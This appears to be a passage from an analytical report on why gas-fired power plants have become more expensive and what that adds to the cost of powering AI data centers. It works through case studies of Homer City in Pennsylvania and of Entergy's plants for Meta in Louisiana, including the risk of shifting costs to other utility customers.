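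Demand could weaken before supply catches up. Luckow notes growing local and state resistance to data centers, and Wood Mackenzie expects turbine orders to peak in 2026. Orders may already be slowing, judging by the headline of a November report from Industrial Info Resources, *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*. Fewer new orders would not lower prices immediately, though, because turbine makers already have years of work under contract.

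E3 sees no sign of relief in gas plant costs this decade but forecasts "significant moderation" in the 2030s, by an amount that varies with the scenario. Lazard also expects increases before any easing. Newell and colleagues expect prices to stay high and volatile for several years, until manufacturers and the workforce can meet demand. These forecasts deserve some skepticism. GridLab notes that as recently as 2022, the market expected turbine prices to fall by 5 to 10%. Instead, they rose by more than 70% after inflation by January 2025.

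Increasing the supply of turbines would not by itself return plants to their old cost. If turbine prices fell to their 2019 level, a $2,600/kW plant would still cost $2,075 to $2,250/kW. A larger drop would also require cheaper construction, and turbine makers cannot increase the supply of electricians, welders and experienced contractors. E3 lists labor and grid connections alongside turbines as causes of the near-term increase, and expects costs to moderate only as both supply and demand adapt.

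Anyone building now risks competing later with plants that cost less. In the PJM study, the owner fixes the price of major equipment about five months into a 50-month project and cannot benefit if prices fall afterwards. To illustrate this risk, Newell and colleagues calculated the revenue needed by a company without guaranteed customers. If it expected high power-market revenues to last only three years, it would need $1,211 per megawatt per day during those years, about 50% more than the $813 it would need if revenues stayed level for the plant's 20-year life.

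## What the increase adds to the cost of AI data center power

A rise in a plant's construction cost from $1,000 to $2,500/kW adds about $20 to the cost of each megawatt-hour (MWh) it sells to a data center running day and night. That is almost as much as the plant spends on fuel per MWh. The increase is a small part of an AI data center's cost, but other customers may have to pay it if the data center closes early.

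### From dollars per kilowatt to dollars per megawatt-hour

A plant's owner recovers the construction cost through an annual capital charge, the percentage of that cost it must collect each year to repay lenders and investors and to pay taxes. One kilowatt of capacity running all year produces 8.76 MWh. The capacity factor is the plant's actual output as a share of that maximum. Then

capital cost per MWh = ($/kW × annual capital charge) ÷ (8.76 × capacity factor)

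With a 10% charge and an 85% capacity factor, the old and new plant costs give

$1,000 × 0.10 ÷ (8.76 × 0.85) ≈ $13

$2,500 × 0.10 ÷ (8.76 × 0.85) ≈ $34

Fuel costs about $22/MWh if the plant burns 6,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour and gas costs $3.45 per million Btu. A data center that draws a constant gigawatt uses 8.76 million MWh a year, so the more expensive plant would add about $176 million to its annual bill.

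This is the capital part of the formula in EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook* (2026). The full formula adds fuel and maintenance to get the levelized cost, which is the average price per MWh that covers the cost of building and running a plant over its life.

The result depends heavily on the capital charge. EIA uses 9% in a worked example for a wind turbine. Lazard assumes that lenders want 8% and shareholders 12%, so its figures for combined-cycle plants imply a charge of 11.5 to 13.6%. A charge in that range means that the $1,500/kW gap between current quotes and the old standard estimate adds $23 to $27/MWh. The increase between the two Mill Creek units in Kentucky was smaller. It was $767/kW when the utilities applied to build the second unit, and about $1,170/kW after they raised their estimate in December 2026. At a 10% charge, those increases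 add about $10/MWh and $16/MWh.

### Published levelized costs

Lazard puts the levelized cost of a new combined-cycle plant at $51 to $129/MWh. Most of that range comes from how much the plant runs. The low-end plant costs $1,450/kW and has a capacity factor of 90%, while the high-end plant costs $2,100/kW and has a capacity factor of 30%. Capital accounts for $25/MWh of the low estimate and $92/MWh of the high one. If the more expensive plant also ran at 90%, its capital cost would fall to about $31/MWh, only $6 more than the cheaper plant's.

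Lazard also gives an illustrative figure of $107/MWh for plants costing $2,400 to $2,600/kW, the range of recent quotes. It does not state the capacity factor, but its other inputs suggest roughly 50%. A plant serving a data center would have a much higher capacity factor. With Lazard's financing costs and an 85% capacity factor, a $2,500/kW plant would produce power for about $70/MWh.

EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) shows the same effect with the construction cost held nearly constant. Its main case includes a 2024 federal rule under which a new gas plant without carbon capture can run at no more than 40% of capacity. Power from such a plant costs $77/MWh, compared with $56 without the rule. The limit adds $21/MWh, about the same as the $20 that the full $1,500/kW rise in construction costs adds for a data center. For a plant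 held to 40%, that rise would add $43/MWh.

EIA's $56 is based on a plant cost of not much more than $1,000/kW. Adding $20 gives about $76, reasonably close to the $70 from Lazard's inputs. Both figures exclude most pipeline costs and the cost of delivering power over the grid.

### The plant's share of a data center's cost

It is usually unclear whether the published cost of a data center includes the chips. *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site* (Patel, 2026) describes a planned $100 billion AI campus in Kentucky with 4.6 gigawatts of its own generation, or about $22 billion per gigawatt. An extra $1.5 billion per gigawatt of power plant would be 7% of that amount.

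The share looks much larger for Hyperion, the campus that Meta is building in Louisiana. Singerman (2026), in *Data centers' AI boom spurs new natural gas power plans*, put its cost at $27 billion for 5 gigawatts, or $5.4 billion per gigawatt. The extra plant cost of $1.5 billion per gigawatt is 28% of that. But the $27 billion very likely leaves out most of the chips, because Hyperion's cost per gigawatt is a quarter of the Kentucky campus's. The $100 billion figure for Kentucky may leave some out too. If a complete data center cost $50 billion per gigawatt, the extra plant cost would be 3%.

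### Whether AI companies will pay any price

These percentages underlie the argument that AI companies will outbid everyone else for gas plants. A data center without power earns nothing, while its owner keeps paying for capital and its chips become outdated. At 10% a year, the capital for a $22 billion data center costs about $180 million a month. A month of delay therefore costs about as much as a year of the extra $20/MWh.

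The comparison is closer over the life of the plant. At an 85% capacity factor, a constant gigawatt of demand needs about 1.18 gigawatts of plant, which costs $1.76 billion more than it used to, or about as much as almost ten months of delay. Paying the higher price makes sense for a company whose finished data center would otherwise wait a year or more for power. But a company that knows its power will be late can delay buying chips. It then loses mainly the profit it would have made, which is much harder to estimate.

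Some evidence suggests that speed matters this much to buyers. According to a Citigroup report cited in Energy Connects' *Entergy to Build Three Gas Plants for Meta's Biggest Data Center*, Louisiana's regulator sped up its approval after the utility Entergy argued that Meta might otherwise build in another state. But Entergy wanted a quick approval, so its argument is weak evidence of what a delay would have cost Meta. Meta's agreement to seven further plants after prices had risen is stronger evidence.

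Power costs more than the simple calculation implies because every plant sometimes breaks down or closes for maintenance, so a data center needs backup. The grid operator PJM counts a combined-cycle plant at only 78% of its rating when it works out how much capacity it can rely on, according to Lazard. In Louisiana, the ten plants that Entergy has built or proposed for Meta total about 7.5 gigawatts, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Louisiana Regulators Fast-Track Proposal Tripling Number of Gas Plants* (2026). That is 50% more than Hyperion's 5 gigawatts. A data center that paid for 1.5 gigawatts of plant per gigawatt of demand would face an increase of about $26/MWh instead of $20, unless it could sell the surplus. The margin in Louisiana may be smaller, since Meta also plans a second data center next door, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Meta Demands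 More Energy & Entergy Plans for More Gas-Fired Power* (2026).

Higher gas prices could add about as much to the data center's power costs as higher construction costs have. Each extra dollar per million Btu adds $6.50/MWh, or $57 million a year for a data center that draws a constant gigawatt. Gas would have to rise from $3.45 to about $6.55 per million Btu to match the increase from construction. A company that can afford one increase can probably afford the other, but the gas price can keep changing after the plant is complete and its construction cost is fixed.

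Alternatives limit how much a buyer will pay for a combined-cycle plant. One is a simple-cycle plant, which Lazard estimates costs $1,100 to $1,650/kW. At the middle of that range, it would save about $15/MWh in capital compared with a $2,500/kW combined-cycle plant but use about $15/MWh more in gas. On these figures, combined-cycle plants have lost nearly all of their cost advantage for serving constant demand. But quotes for simple-cycle plants may also have risen above Lazard's range, and buyers of large ones need turbines from the same few manufacturers.

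Data centers that use fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, avoid the queue for turbines. Proctor (2026) reported in *Brookfield, Bloom Energy Expand AI Infrastructure Partnership to $25 Billion* that the fuel cell maker Bloom Energy and the investment firm Brookfield had increased their project financing fivefold in nine months. Investors evidently expect data centers to buy a lot of power generated without turbines.

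The biggest problem with the outbidding argument is that high bids add little to the supply of turbines for several years. GridLab found that new combined-cycle plants often could not open before 2030 or 2031. A new buyer who wants power sooner has to take over another buyer's place in the queue or find a developer who already has turbines. High bidders can therefore get turbines ahead of others, and their bids can raise the price for everyone.

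### Homer City

The Homer City project in western Pennsylvania shows the value of securing turbines early. A private developer, Homer City Redevelopment, announced in April 2025 that it would replace a closed coal plant with up to 4.5 gigawatts of gas generation for data centers. It said it had already secured many of the components with long delivery times, including seven large GE Vernova turbines.

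The developer expected to spend more than $10 billion, not including the data centers, which would cost billions more. Dividing $10 billion by 4,500 megawatts gives the $2,222/kW in GridLab's study. This figure is approximate because the budget covers "power infrastructure and site readiness", so some of the money may go toward preparing land for the data centers. The site already has transmission lines, substations and water access from the coal plant, which keeps the cost down.

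The budget has barely changed since then. In November 2026, WPXI's *Homer City Energy Campus installs first equipment* (2026) still called the project a $10 billion gas plant, although quotes for new plants had risen considerably. The developer may have fixed its main prices early, or it may not have updated a round number.

The project fell behind schedule even though the developer had turbines. The developer first expected to produce power by 2027. It now aims for early 2028, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Seeks Federal Loan Guarantee; 2 of 7 Gas Turbines Set* (2026). At a financing rate of 10% a year, each year of delay on a $10 billion plant could add up to $1 billion in costs, depending on how much the developer has already spent.

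Utility customers are not obliged to cover the plant's costs, so its investors and lenders bear the risk. Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Update* (2026) reported in October that Amazon's plan for 36 data centers beside the plant was still under county review. If Amazon does not build them, the plant can sell their share of its power to the regional grid, which will receive some of its output anyway. A federal loan guarantee would move some of the lenders' risk to taxpayers.

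### Entergy's plants for Meta

In Louisiana, a regulated utility is building the plants. The state's Public Service Commission approved the first three 4–1 in August 2025. The Lens, a New Orleans news site, put their cost at $3.2 billion. Their total capacity is 2,262 megawatts, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). The cost per kilowatt is therefore about $1,415.

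Entergy then applied to build seven more plants. Singerman reports a cost of $12.9 billion for 5.2 gigawatts, or about $2,480/kW, 75% more than for the first three. With a 10% capital charge and an 85% capacity factor, the capital cost rises from $19 to $33/MWh.

The starting figure looks suspiciously low, though. The first three plants were budgeted at $3.2 billion, an average of $1.07 billion each. Entergy's Legend plant in Texas has the same capacity as each of them, 754 megawatts, but was budgeted at $1.6 billion. The $3.2 billion may leave out costs that the Texas budget includes, or Entergy may have set it too low. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (Hawkins, 2026) reported in November that one of the three was over its original budget. If the first plants end up costing as much as Legend, the later ones will cost only 17% more per kilowatt.

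Fortune (2026) put the cost of all ten plants at nearly $11 billion, less than Singerman's later figure for the seven new ones alone. Fortune may have applied the old price of $1,415/kW to all ten plants, since their combined 7.46 gigawatts would cost $10.6 billion at that price. Singerman's higher figure fits better with Entergy's spending plans. In April 2026, the company raised its four-year capital budget by nearly a third to $57 billion, mainly for Meta's plants, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion* (2026).

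### Who pays when a utility builds

A utility normally recovers the cost of a plant from all its customers over several decades. When it builds for one large customer, a contract or a special rate determines how much of the cost that customer must cover. Special rates often require a minimum payment, a long commitment and a fee for leaving early. Singerman cites the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, which counted 20 states that had approved at least one such rate by late June 2026 and nine more that were considering them. But most states, including those that Entergy serves, still lacked effective safeguards against shifting data center costs to other customers.

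Meta's contracts run for 15 years, about half the life of a gas plant. If a utility recovers the construction cost in equal yearly amounts over 30 years, half of it is still unpaid after 15. That is $500 million per gigawatt for a $1,000/kW plant and $1.25 billion for a $2,500/kW plant. If a data center left after five years without paying an exit fee, almost $2.1 billion per gigawatt of the more expensive plant would still be unpaid.

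On the same assumption, Entergy would still have to recover about $8 billion of the $16 billion total cost of its ten plants when the contracts end. Meta could pay more than half of the cost within 15 years if its rates are high enough. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025), which set out the deal for the first three plants, contains sealed information.

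Entergy says that Meta is paying its full cost and that the agreement for the seven new plants will save other customers $2.65 billion, a figure reported in Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026). When the first three plants won approval, the company argued that if Meta leaves after 15 years, customers will inherit generators that can replace Entergy's aging fleet in 2041. BizMagSB quoted an Entergy planner calling the generators "a gift paid for by Meta".

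That argument is stronger for three plants than for ten. Customers would gain from plants they needed anyway, particularly if Meta had already paid for half. But the ten plants could supply more than six times New Orleans's peak demand, and Entergy might not have that much old capacity to replace in one year. New plants could also be cheaper by then, which would make these plants less valuable.

Customers face a greater risk if Meta leaves before the contract ends. Logan Burke, head of the consumer group Alliance for Affordable Energy, told News From The States that customers would then depend on the commission to make Entergy absorb the losses, which the commission had not done in the past. Consumer and environmental groups have sought more information about Meta's plans. An administrative law judge recommended that the commission make data on jobs and power demand available through subpoenas,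 but the commissioners voted three to one against this in August 2026 (McEwen, 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*). Without a forecast of Meta's demand, it is hard to judge how likely the plants are to stand idle.

The commission is due to vote on the seven plants on December 16, 2026, under a procedure that limits its review to eight months. Opponents have asked a judge to stop the vote, as Hawkins reported in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (2026). They argue that the commission adopted the fast-track procedure without telling the public.

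Data centers compete with utilities for the same turbines, so even a contract that made Meta pay for everything would not fully protect other customers. Higher turbine prices add roughly $350 to $525/kW to the cost of a combined-cycle plant. For a utility that needs a 645-megawatt plant to serve homes and local businesses, that is $225 to $340 million, though data center demand caused only part of the increase.
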